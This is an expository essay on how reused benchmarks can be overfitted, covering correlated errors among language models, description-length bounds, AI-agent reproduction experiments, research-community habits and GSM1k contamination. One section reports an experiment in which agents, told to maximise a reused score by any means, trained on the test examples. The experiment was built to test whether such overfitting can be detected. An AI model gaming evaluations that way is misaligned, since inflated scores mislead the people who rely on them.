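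Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

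This kind of agreement weakens the class argument, because an attacker who knows which wrong answers are tempting has fewer plausible labels to consider. Two models that agree 60% of the time when both are wrong are effectively choosing at random among 1.7 wrong answers instead of three. On Hugging Face, the equivalent number is 2.4 instead of about eight.

The precision of a paired comparison depends on how often the two models are wrong on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 current models from nine companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of nearly solved benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Errors were almost as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. By the rule above, testing two such models on the same questions reduces the number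 of questions needed by about 40%, which is useful but less than the reduction for the ImageNet models. At this level of correlation, the one-point gap between A and B would be about three standard errors.

Models also make similar errors on true-or-false judgments, where the class argument cannot apply. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether statements were true. The models' errors on the false statements had an average correlation of 0.25. When Gorbett and colleagues used one simple method to read verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their answers, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them.

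More capable models seem to be more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that agreement beyond chance rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, detecting a given accuracy gap between two top models will take fewer questions, although the gaps may also get smaller.

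Goel and colleagues also tested Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use. They took a Mamba model and a transformer from the same developer and compared each with two transformers from other developers. The Mamba model was less similar to those two than the transformer was. With so few models, this is only weak evidence that architecture affects similarity, and the researchers think training data and fine-tuning may matter more.

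It is less clear what makes the models similar. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found little pattern in the errors of 24 models beyond overall skill. The largest remaining pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. But Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that pairs of models whose writing shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. They measured shared structure by how well two models' answers to open-ended prompts compressed together. The effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

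Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. In a larger test, Chen found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. Like the "impossible" images, these problems give no model an advantage by luck, whether they are too hard or have faulty official answers.

The remaining differences between models still leave room for overfitting. The best of Chen's 15 models got 85% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, but 97% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15. An attacker who used test scores to choose among the models' answers, as in Allouah and Duchi's experiment, could in principle gain up to 12 percentage points over the best model.

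Ordinary ways of combining models fall far short of such gains. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a new legal benchmark, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On Chen's easier mix of benchmarks, programs trained to pick the best model for each question scored barely higher than the single best model used throughout. A developer who combines a few models is therefore unlikely to overfit this much by accident, but one who repeatedly uses test scores to choose which model answers each question could.

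## Do methods that fit in a short description resist overfitting?

A researcher can overfit a test set only if information about it gets into her model. Suppose she explains her winning method in a few words to an expert who has never seen any scores on that test set, and the expert builds an equally good model from the explanation. The expert's model can then contain only as much information about the test set as those few words conveyed, which is very little. This argument gives tighter guarantees than the Ladder, but they still leave a margin of a few percentage points, and the argument depends heavily on what the expert already knew.

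### Counting the possible descriptions

A description of k bits (zeros or ones) can take 2ᵏ forms. If the expert turns each of them into one particular model, without using the test set, then only 2ᵏ models are possible. The union bound covers all of them, whichever one the researcher picks, and with probability 1 − δ every score on n test examples is within

*ε = √( (k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )*

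of the true accuracy. For 10,000 examples and 95% probability, the margin is 2.3 points for 10 bits, 6.0 for 100 bits and 18.7 for 1,000 bits. The number of models the researcher tried does not appear in the formula. She may have scored a million of them, each in response to the last, as long as she can describe the final one briefly.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* applied this old argument to adaptive reuse and showed that description lengths add up over the stages of a project. If the first stage passes on 10 bits about the test data and the second 20, later work depends on at most 30 bits, however the researcher uses them.

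The majority-vote attack needs a long description, with one bit for each of the 1,000 coin-tossing models. With only the first 100 of those bits, the expert could rebuild a vote of 100 models, which would inflate the score by about three points instead of ten.

### Rip van Winkle's Razor

The obvious descriptions of a neural network are far too long. A list of its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, runs to millions of bits, and the formula then gives a margin of more than 100 points. The computer code is also long, because it relies on large libraries. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, instead measured how long a description a referee would need to train a similar model.

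The imaginary referee knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since, like Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years. The researcher can leave out anything he already knows, which keeps her description short. Because he knows no later work, his knowledge is independent of the test set. For ImageNet, she can tell him to "train with momentum 0.9", since momentum was a standard technique by 2012. She has to spell out batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, because it came later and might have become popular by raising scores on this test set.

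The description contains no learned parameters. The referee uses the training set and his own random numbers to train a model, which ends up with different parameters but similar accuracy. A method counts as reproducible only if it works from most random starting points, so a researcher can't rely on one lucky training run.

Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for two well-known ImageNet models, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, and counted the bits as follows:

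- **Formulas and network designs** become diagrams of boxes and arrows. Batch normalisation has 12 boxes, so a box's number takes 4 bits. The arrows take 60 bits in all and the labels 33, which makes roughly 100.
- **English text** counts as 1 bit per character, about the rate at which a good language model can compress Wikipedia. As an alternative, they counted 10 bits per word, enough to pick one from a list of 875. That is the size of the approved vocabulary for aircraft maintenance manuals, and they reasoned that training a network is no harder than flying an airliner.

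They also calculated a version in which the referee already knows AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 competition. AlexNet's developers had worked on the 2010 data and had to submit their paper before the 2012 contest began, so their methods may be independent of the 2012 images. Both later models inherited much of their training procedure from AlexNet. The table gives error rates in percent, allowing five guesses per image.

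| Model | Error on the 50,000 validation images | What the referee knows | Length (bits) | Highest plausible true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49 | AlexNet | 426 to 556 | 7.39 to 7.89 |
| ResNet-152 | 4.49 | Not AlexNet | 729 to 1,032 | 8.49 to 9.49 |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29 | AlexNet | 362 to 454 | 8.08 to 8.47 |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29 | Not AlexNet | 741 to 980 | 9.55 to 10.35 |

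Overfitting could therefore account for at most about 3 to 5 points. The formula above gives 5.5 points for 426 bits, but Arora and Zhang got 2.9 with a version that adjusts for scores near 100% varying less by chance.

Even the highest figure in the table is below the 11% error of the 2013 competition winner, so the bound is enough to show that some of the later progress was real. It is too loose to show that ResNet-152 is better than DenseNet-264, since only 0.8 points separate them. ImageNet rankings were reliable for much smaller differences than this bound can guarantee.

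The count involves some judgment, because nobody has written the full 875-word vocabulary for deep learning, and a list drawn up in 2021 could favour terms that had proved useful on ImageNet. But small errors matter little, since another 100 bits would widen the 2.9-point margin by only about 0.4 points. A more serious problem is that nobody gave the descriptions to such a referee, so we don't know whether they would have been enough.

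### Agents that start with no memory

No human expert can forget the last ten years, but an AI agent can start a task with no memory of earlier runs. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this in the experiments of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Three agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, had separate roles:

1. The *explorer* changed a training program, trained a model and saw its score on a set of examples that it reused throughout. It repeated this for up to several hundred rounds.
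2. For each new record, the *compressor* read the explorer's notes and code and described the method in a prompt of at most 64 tokens, then in one of at most 32. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. The *reproducer* received only the prompt, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the reused examples, the scores or the explorer's work, and it was not allowed to tune its model.

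Another set of examples, which no agent saw, served as fresh data. The eight datasets covered income prediction from census records, artificial gene data, sentence sentiment, two image classification tasks (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), image generation, language modelling and human preference modelling.

The explorers set 41 records, and their scores on the reused and fresh examples stayed close throughout. Bertran and colleagues counted a reproduction as successful if its score on the reused examples was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's. The reproducers succeeded for 38 of the 41 records, both with 64 tokens and with 32. The three failures were two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model.

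To find how short a prompt can be before it fails, the researchers cut one further, from 64 tokens down to 4. The prompt described a 12-layer language model with about 30 non-default choices, and five reproducers tried each version. Their results on fresh data were as good as the explorer's down to 16 tokens, but much worse at 8. The 8-token prompt no longer included the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), the relative width of some layers or a technique for stabilising attention. The researchers tested these shorter prompts only on language modelling, so 16 tokens may not be enough for other tasks.

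The prompts did contain useful information. On six datasets, reproducers given an empty prompt did about as well as the explorer's first model and never came close to its later ones.

The formal guarantee for the prompts is weak because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt and 5,000 examples, the margin is almost 20 points. A bound that gave more weight to plausible prompts would be tighter, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to construct one.

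### Feedback of one bit

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model it submitted had beaten the best so far. Unlike the original Ladder, this rule never showed a score and did not require a minimum lead. Instead, the researchers decided in advance to allow at most 50 submissions and seven records.

Everything the explorer knew about the reused examples was then a list of yes-or-no answers. The first model always sets a record, so by the seventh record the number of possible lists is at most the number of ways to choose six of the other 49 submissions. That is about 14 million, so 24 bits are enough to describe the list. With 5,000 examples, the union bound gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first record, before the explorer has learned anything, and 4.7 points for the seventh. With 95% probability, the margins hold for all seven records at once.

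The table gives the results for the five classification tasks. The tighter margin again uses the fact that scores near 100% vary less.

| Task | Reused examples | Records | Final accuracy (%) | Basic margin (points) | Tighter margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gene data | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Sentiment | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
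| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

ImageNet accuracy was low because each model had to train from scratch within ten minutes. Scores on the reused and fresh examples differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the margins.

On fresh data from all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that exact scores add little because the agents mostly choose between clearly different methods. If so, even an agent that sees every score may make little use of the fine detail that the majority-vote attack depends on.

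### Can compression reveal overfitting?

If short prompts could reproduce every high score, including inflated ones, reproducing a score would be no evidence against overfitting. Bertran and colleagues therefore tried to make the explorers overfit. They told the explorers to maximise the score on the reused examples by any means, and let them see the examples and their labels. On some tasks they also made overfitting easier by adding wrong labels or using far fewer examples, such as 200 CIFAR-10 images instead of 5,000.

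The explorers soon began to train on the reused examples. At 38 of 102 records, their score on these examples was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than their score on fresh data. In all 38 cases, reproducers given prompts of up to 128 tokens failed to match the explorer. They also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases, and those 6 failures would have been false alarms.

This tests a rather crude form of cheating. The explorers had put test examples into the training data, which is contamination rather than adaptive reuse, and the reproducers could not do the same because they did not have the examples. A short prompt might still pass on subtler overfitting. For example, an explorer could try a million random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) and use 20 bits to pass on the one that happened to score best. On 10,000 examples, the bound allows this to inflate the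 score by up to 3 points.

The 5% threshold would also miss overfitting of a few points. On CIFAR-10, a reproducer with 89.3% accuracy would count as successful when the explorer had 94%, despite making almost twice as many errors. On two other tasks, reproducers with an empty prompt came within 5% of the final model in the table, reaching 91.1% on fresh data for sentiment and 79.2% for income. Successful reproductions on these two tasks are therefore weak evidence that the prompt captured the explorer's gains.

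### What the reproducer already knew

Unlike Rip van Winkle, Claude has read about years of work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including which techniques did best on their test sets. One of the language-modelling prompts starts "12L 768 6h128 rope", which means 12 layers of width 768, six attention heads of size 128 and a particular way of encoding word positions. The reproducer understands this only because it knows the recent literature. If a technique became popular partly through luck on a benchmark, a prompt could refer to it by a short name, and the prompt's length would not reflect that luck.

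Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have memorised parts of the reused data, but they point out that the explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and that very short prompts failed. This is good evidence that Claude could not simply recall the winning method, but it does not show that Claude's background knowledge is independent of the test set, which the bound requires.

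The fresh data can't settle the question for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet either. The researchers randomly split each benchmark's standard evaluation images, reusing one half and keeping the other as fresh data. But human researchers had already chosen methods by their scores on both halves. Any overfitting this had built into the field's shared knowledge would raise scores on both halves equally, so the experiment measures only the overfitting the agents added. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating it with datasets collected after the model's training ended.

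The experiment with one-bit feedback also gives the stronger formal guarantee, because its bound covers the explorer's own models. The bound for short prompts covers only the model that the reproducer trains. If that model matches the explorer's, this suggests that the explorer's method was simple too, but the explorer's model might still have an inflated score.

### Do other research agents overfit?

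Agents may also search differently from people. One explorer working for a few hundred rounds searches far less than thousands of research groups that build on one another's papers for a decade. Other agents provide some further evidence, but their searches were also short.

Earlier agents that worked on old Kaggle contests often did worse on the final test data the longer they searched, which looked like overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to unreliable scoring. The agents had scored themselves on changing splits of the data, so lucky splits and programming errors could produce falsely high scores. With this self-scoring, the agents' average percentile on the contest leaderboards was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When the researchers instead scored every model on the same hidden examples, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same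 period. Choosing the final model by its score on these reused examples worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen ones. They still warn that real overfitting may appear once agents have more computing power.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found a noticeable gap between the model an agent chose by validation score and the best model it had produced. The gap was a particular problem when successive attempts shared little information. The paper suggests that the gap may grow with the number of different validation methods, not the number of submissions, but does not test this. Its comparison of remedies was too small to support firm conclusions.

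A short description offers less protection against overfitting in statistical analysis than on large benchmarks. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports that a language model produces false positives when it repeatedly searches the same experimental outcomes and chooses which analysis to report. Each analysis may be easy to describe, but if there is no real effect, the best of 14 independent analyses tested at the 5% level will look significant about half the time. Specifying which one was chosen takes only four bits. Benchmarks with thousands of examples can tolerate far more bits when models differ by several points.

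### Why should good methods be short?

The theory doesn't require a good method to have a short description, but many do, partly because training fills in the details. A network's millions of parameters come mainly from the training set, and the researcher uses the test set only to choose how to train it. She may still make many choices, so the length of the description also depends on how precisely she has to make them.

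Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 models with random hyperparameters in each of three cases: a small language model, a language classifier and an ImageNet network. Near the best hyperparameters, performance followed a simple pattern, like the bottom of a smooth bowl with some random noise. This pattern held for 34% to 57% of the random configurations. Some hyperparameters, or combinations of them, hardly mattered, so the pattern had fewer effective dimensions than there were hyperparameters.

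Larger models seem to be less sensitive still. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible result rose from 7.9% for a language model with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for one with 134 million. The effective number of settings fell towards one as models grew.

We can convert these shares into description lengths. Suppose the researcher and the expert share a numbered list of random settings, which they drew up in advance. If 28.1% of all settings are good enough, one of the first few on the list will probably do, and giving its number takes about log₂(1/0.281), or 1.8 bits. For the smaller model it takes about 3.7 bits. Greater precision costs more. In the bowl model without noise, the share of settings within a distance t of the best result is proportional to

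*t^(γ/2)*

where γ is the effective number of settings. Each time the researcher halves t, the description therefore grows by γ/2 bits, which is half a bit if γ is 1 and three bits if γ is 6.

This explains why a method's settings can be described briefly, but only within a range that experienced researchers have already chosen. It does not explain why useful inventions such as batch normalisation fit into about 100 bits. Some methods with long descriptions also get high test scores, such as the majority-vote attack. Researchers may rarely find such methods because they look for ideas they can explain, and because other groups can build only on what a paper conveys.

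## Do the habits of the research community keep benchmarks useful?

If other groups can build only on what a paper conveys, the way researchers work together may provide some of the protection. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) argues that the community's norms and practices did more than statistical method to spare machine learning a replication crisis like those in psychology and medicine, where many published findings did not reappear in repeated experiments. This explanation is plausible, but the habits it credits also speed up adaptive reuse, and overfitting has stayed small even where several of those habits were missing.

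### Three habits that could protect a ranking

Machine learning has few rules about how to arrive at a method. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on Hardt's research group describes the principle as "anything goes", with the benchmark as the only check. Freiesleben and Zezulka use Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the requirement that a new algorithm beat the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. Hardt's essay for the institute, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, describes the fierce competition, large stock of shared software, and custom of carrying designs from one dataset to another that grew up around this rule. Each of these habits could protect a ranking differently.

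Competition makes researchers care more about the order of the models than about their scores. Groups that want to publish must beat the same rivals on the same test images, so they all have reason to tune hard. If tuning inflates every score by about the same amount, the order stays the same, as it mostly did when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every design on the test set. Rivals also have reason to check a surprising lead. But competition also rewards small gains, which are the most likely to be luck.

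When researchers share code, people who did not invent the method run it, find mistakes, change parts of it and drop it if it keeps breaking. Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, makes this point about statistical software, where more users mean more testers and more ways for a method to fail. However, running the code again on the original test images cannot reveal adaptive overfitting, because a model that fits those particular images too closely will score well on them again.

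Trying a method on other data can reveal whether it has overfitted to a benchmark's test set. According to Hardt, developers often searched for network designs on CIFAR-10, which was small and needed little compute, and then scaled up the promising ones to ImageNet. A design that had only fitted the quirks of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would probably have lost its advantage on ImageNet, and few people would have kept using it.

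An invented example shows how strong this filter could be. Suppose 100 published changes each seem to improve a model on a reused test set, but only 20 really help. On a new dataset, a change that helps has an 80% chance of showing a clear gain, and a useless one has a 16% chance. Researchers test the changes on a series of new datasets and, after each one, keep only those that showed a gain.

| New datasets passed | Changes that help | Changes that were only lucky | Share that help (%) |
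|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 13 | 56 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 86 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 97 |

Testing on three new datasets removes almost all the lucky results, but also half the good ideas. Nobody has measured the real rates, though, and the filter only affects which methods people use, so all 100 scores remain on the leaderboard. This filter may partly explain the good results of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replications, because they mostly tested widely reused designs.

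### Donoho's three practices

A broader account of the same habits comes from Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, rejects the idea that recent progress in AI is the start of a "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence. He attributes the progress to three research practices that matured in the 2010s, which he calls *frictionless reproducibility* when they occur together:

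- Researchers share their data.
- They share code that lets others rerun the whole experiment exactly.
- They compete in open challenges, each with a public dataset, a defined task, a numerical score and a leaderboard.

"Frictionless" means that anyone can get all of this immediately and without permission, ideally with one line of code. Previously, a researcher who wanted to repeat an experiment had to piece it together from the paper and some partial code. Undocumented steps made experienced researchers distrust other groups' results. Now a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, modify it and share the new version.

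Donoho thinks that all three practices are necessary, and describes what goes wrong when one is missing.

| Missing practice | What researchers lack | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | A common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Shared code | A way to build on the winner's method | The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest |
| Open challenges | A defined task and a score to improve | Exploratory data analysis |

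This argument is about why progress was fast, not why test sets stayed reliable. On its own, faster copying should make a benchmark go stale sooner, because it allows more rounds of adaptive reuse and because everyone who starts from the winner's code also copies whatever scored well by luck. Donoho comes closest to this problem when he discusses contests without shared code, where he writes that a winning method may be a set of random tweaks that came first because of noise. He relies on review by the community to recognise the advances that matter. Reviewers who can see the code may well reject an arbitrary collection of tweaks, but they would find it much harder to spot a sensible idea that scored well only by luck.

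Donoho's evidence is mostly examples and his own observation of the field over several decades. Other causes could explain much of the speed of progress. By his estimate, the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times greater than at the start of the smartphone era, and companies have spent billions on deep learning. His history also includes contests that raised face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human level before deep learning. Some of DARPA's biometric contests let entrants keep their methods secret, so open code may speed up progress without being necessary for it.

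A case from political science supports his view that sharing data and code is not enough. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined 12 papers on civil war prediction that had shared both. Four of them claimed that machine learning beat older statistical methods. All four contained errors, and correcting them removed the large advantage. The papers had no common challenge with a fixed task and test data. Sharing allowed other researchers to find the errors but did not prevent them.

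### Research as distributed optimisation

Benjamin Recht, one of the researchers who rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, agrees with Donoho that these practices are important. In his reply, *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility*, he compares them to distributed optimisation, in which many computers work on one problem and exchange results. In this analogy, each research group is a computer that tries to maximise the benchmark score and shares what it finds by publishing code. No one has to direct the search, and a group that follows a bad lead mostly wastes its own time.

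An efficient search for the highest score on 10,000 fixed images should also be an efficient way to overfit them, so the analogy can explain reliable rankings only if the groups are not all maximising the same thing. If one group needs a network for medical scans and another needs one for satellite images, few groups will adopt an idea that helps only on CIFAR-10's test set.

In July 2025, Recht complained that many people around machine learning seem more interested in developing new statistical tests than in understanding why splitting data into training and test sets works so well. He also argued that classical statistics, including the union bound, does not explain this success. That claim is too sweeping, because Arora and Zhang used the union bound to derive a limit on ImageNet overfitting. Their limit is loose, but the social explanation has not yet yielded any figure.

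*Benchmarking Culture* (Recht, 2026) describes machine learning as a field with no foundation beyond evaluation. Researchers persuade one another by showing that a method can predict something and sharing the data and code. A paper that says something cannot be predicted is much less persuasive, because someone may change the rules slightly and succeed. The field therefore keeps a better record of its successes than of its failures, so it is hard to find out how many lucky ideas the community has discarded.

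### Did machine learning avoid a crisis?

Some researchers dispute the premise that the community's habits are sound. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, compare errors in machine learning with those in psychology, prompted by arguments that machine learning has its own replication crisis. Gelman has heard computer scientists lament that much prominent conference work cannot be reproduced, and he blames the incentives. A professor may supervise many students who each need several papers a year, and each paper has to look like a breakthrough. Real progress can't keep up, so researchers are under pressure to tune a method to one problem and leave out some of the details.

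This is compatible with the replications of the large benchmarks, since the ranking of well-known designs could hold even if many ordinary papers were unreliable. In that case, the community's habits kept bad results from spreading but did not prevent them.

In *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, Gelman (2024) quotes a further doubt from Hullman, who finds it hard to tell how much of the field's success is overfitted to standard benchmarks. She had seen a graph showing that certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer, had hardly improved in seven or eight years on familiar datasets such as ImageNet and MNIST. This shows that progress was slow, but not that the field had overfitted to those datasets.

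*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) raises a different objection, that community pressures help decide which benchmarks become standard and that the choice of tasks can favour some kinds of model over others. A benchmark could then rank models correctly on fresh data and still lead researchers away from a better approach.

Donoho gives a possible example. AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition brought attention and investment to the networks that built on it. Later work, he says, showed that a more explainable kind of network that needed far fewer resources could have achieved the same jump in accuracy. If someone had entered one in 2012, researchers might have built generations of better networks on it too. We can't learn from ImageNet's ranking how good those networks would have been, because nobody built them.

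### Little overfitting without the usual habits

Kaggle's entrants overfitted little even though they did not need to satisfy academic reviewers, and most contests ended before other fields could have tried the winning ideas. Academic publishing and adoption by other fields therefore can't be necessary for limiting overfitting, at least over a few months. But Kaggle's entrants have a strong incentive not to overfit, because they know that hidden examples will decide the final ranking and that they can lose the prize by fitting the public leaderboard too closely, whereas CIFAR-10 never had a hidden final round.

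Bertran, Roth and Wu removed even more of the social setting in their experiments. Their AI agent had no rivals and no one to adopt its ideas, yet it overfitted little. This is evidence that ordinary ways of improving a model do not overfit much, even without a community. But the agent's search was short, and the agent had learned from work that the community had already filtered.

### Are the famous benchmarks survivors?

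The rankings held in all four replications. Even if researchers had picked the four benchmarks at random, this would say little about benchmarks in general. If a share *p* of all benchmarks went stale, the chance of four successes would be

*(1 − p)⁴*

which is still 5% when *p* is 0.53. So the result would be compatible with about half of all benchmarks going stale.

The four were not a random sample, which weakens the evidence further. If 150 of 200 benchmarks went stale and lost their users, a researcher who rebuilt only old benchmarks that were still popular would choose from the other 50 and find that every ranking holds.

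The size of the survivorship bias depends on why researchers keep using a benchmark. If they leave when its gains stop carrying over to their own work, the surviving benchmarks will be unusually reliable. The bias is smaller if they stay because a dataset is small, convenient and familiar to reviewers, since survival then depends less on reliability. Convenience clearly helped CIFAR-10 survive, but researchers may also have kept it because its gains carried over to their work.

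Survivorship of the first kind, in which the community discards stale benchmarks as it discards lucky methods, would be a social mechanism. But the claim that benchmarks do not go stale would then be wrong, because some would go stale and researchers would tend to abandon them. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to build fresh test sets for a random sample of abandoned benchmarks, including forgotten ones.

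### A compass is not a certificate

Habits that reward whatever beats the previous record will, at best, keep a benchmark's ranking of systems correct. *Compass and certificate* (Koyejo, 2026) distinguishes using a benchmark for ranking from another use that people often confuse with it. A benchmark works as a compass when it shows developers which changes are improvements, and as a certificate when its score justifies trusting a system in a particular setting. Koyejo relates this to an older distinction in the evaluation of social programmes between formative evaluation, which helps to improve a programme during development, and summative evaluation, which judges whether the finished programme works.

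Suppose three models score 88, 91 and 94% on a benchmark, and 74, 78 and 83% in real use. The benchmark ranks them correctly, but if the job requires 90% accuracy, two of them would look good enough from their benchmark scores, though none is. If the real figures were 95, 97 and 99%, the order would be the same and all three would be good enough. Correct ranking is therefore no evidence that any of the models has reached a required level.

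Certifying a system may also require ruling out rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, drawn from the conditions in which people will use it. A developer choosing between two designs rarely needs nearly this much testing.

The consequences of a mistake differ too. A team that follows a misleading compass usually wastes only its own time and can change course, but a faulty certificate can expose people who had no part in the decision to a system that isn't ready. Companies can reduce that risk by running a pilot first. Regulators often need evidence before a system is in use, or else have to act after the harm. They also face developers who will optimise for whatever score the rules require. Koyejo notes that certificates exist in narrow fields such as medical devices and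 aviation, but not in a general form for open-ended AI systems.

Koyejo doesn't assume that benchmark rankings are reliable, and calls the ImageNet replication "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". Other pressures, such as training some models more than others for the test task, can change how the models rank.

### What would count against the social explanation?

Forgotten CIFAR-10 papers would provide a direct test. Many reported a small improvement that nobody else adopted. If adoption by other researchers filters out luck, these improvements should shrink more on fresh images than popular ones that were originally the same size. If both kinds held up equally well, adoption could not have filtered out much luck, and the explanation would have to be how individual researchers find their methods. The test would need a much larger set of fresh images than Recht and colleagues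 collected.

The community's habits are changing, which provides another test of whether they keep benchmarks useful. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) finds that companies now present their results mainly in press releases and blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers. In 2025, 11 major developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht traces the change through OpenAI's models. The company supported GPT-2 with fairly standard evaluations, but announced GPT-4 in what he calls a press release formatted like a paper, which featured the model's scores on standardised tests for people.

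Developers compete as fiercely as before, but they share much less of their code and data, and they don't all compete on the same few benchmarks. If their models' rankings still hold on fresh questions, then neither shared code nor a common challenge is essential to keeping benchmarks useful. If the rankings don't hold, that would fit the social explanation, but contamination could also be the cause.

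## Does the pattern hold for language models?

The pattern holds only partly for language models. When researchers wrote new questions for a popular maths test, the leading models did about as well as before, but some other models' scores fell by up to eight points. Such uneven drops can change the ranking, which hardly happened with image models. Language models also rank differently on different tests, largely because their developers have prepared them for some tests more than for others. When every model gets the same preparation, the rankings agree much more closely.

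### What changed after ImageNet

Most competitors on ImageNet trained on the same photographs, so a higher score was a sign of a better method. Developers of language models assemble their own training data and usually keep it secret, so a higher score may come from a better method, more data, or data that resemble the test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers don't publish how much of a test was in the training data, and that outsiders can't measure this without access to the data.

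Results on fresh questions are therefore harder to interpret, because a fall may come from contamination as well as from adaptive overfitting.

A language model may also have scores on dozens of tests, but few models have scores on the same ones. After leaving out rarely used benchmarks and models with few scores, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) covered 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. It found reported scores for only 5,371 of the 52,392 possible combinations, or about 10%. Developers decide which scores to announce, so the gaps are not random.

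### Fresh questions for a grade-school maths test

In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new version of the test, called GSM1k, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They paid people to write new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote others that took a given number of steps to solve. Reviewers checked the problems, and a second person solved each one without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 survived these checks and a final selection that made the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

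The new problems seem to be no harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two early language models trained only on data from before GSM8K came out did about equally well on both sets.

Among the tested models, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was eight points. With this many questions, chance alone would seldom lower the score of a model near 80% by more than about three points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop.

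So scores fell for some models but not for others. On ImageNet, all the neural networks lost similar amounts, so their order barely changed. On GSM8K, a model that lost eight points could fall behind rivals that had scored several points lower, as model D did in the invented bird benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues also tested some lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of freely available models. Many of these did much worse on the new problems, so their high rankings were partly undeserved.

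GSM8K could still separate strong models from weak ones. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters. But a lead of a few points on GSM8K was poor evidence that one model was better than another.

Memorisation explains some of the drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Much of the variation remains unexplained, and developers may also have chosen models by their GSM8K scores or trained them on very similar problems.

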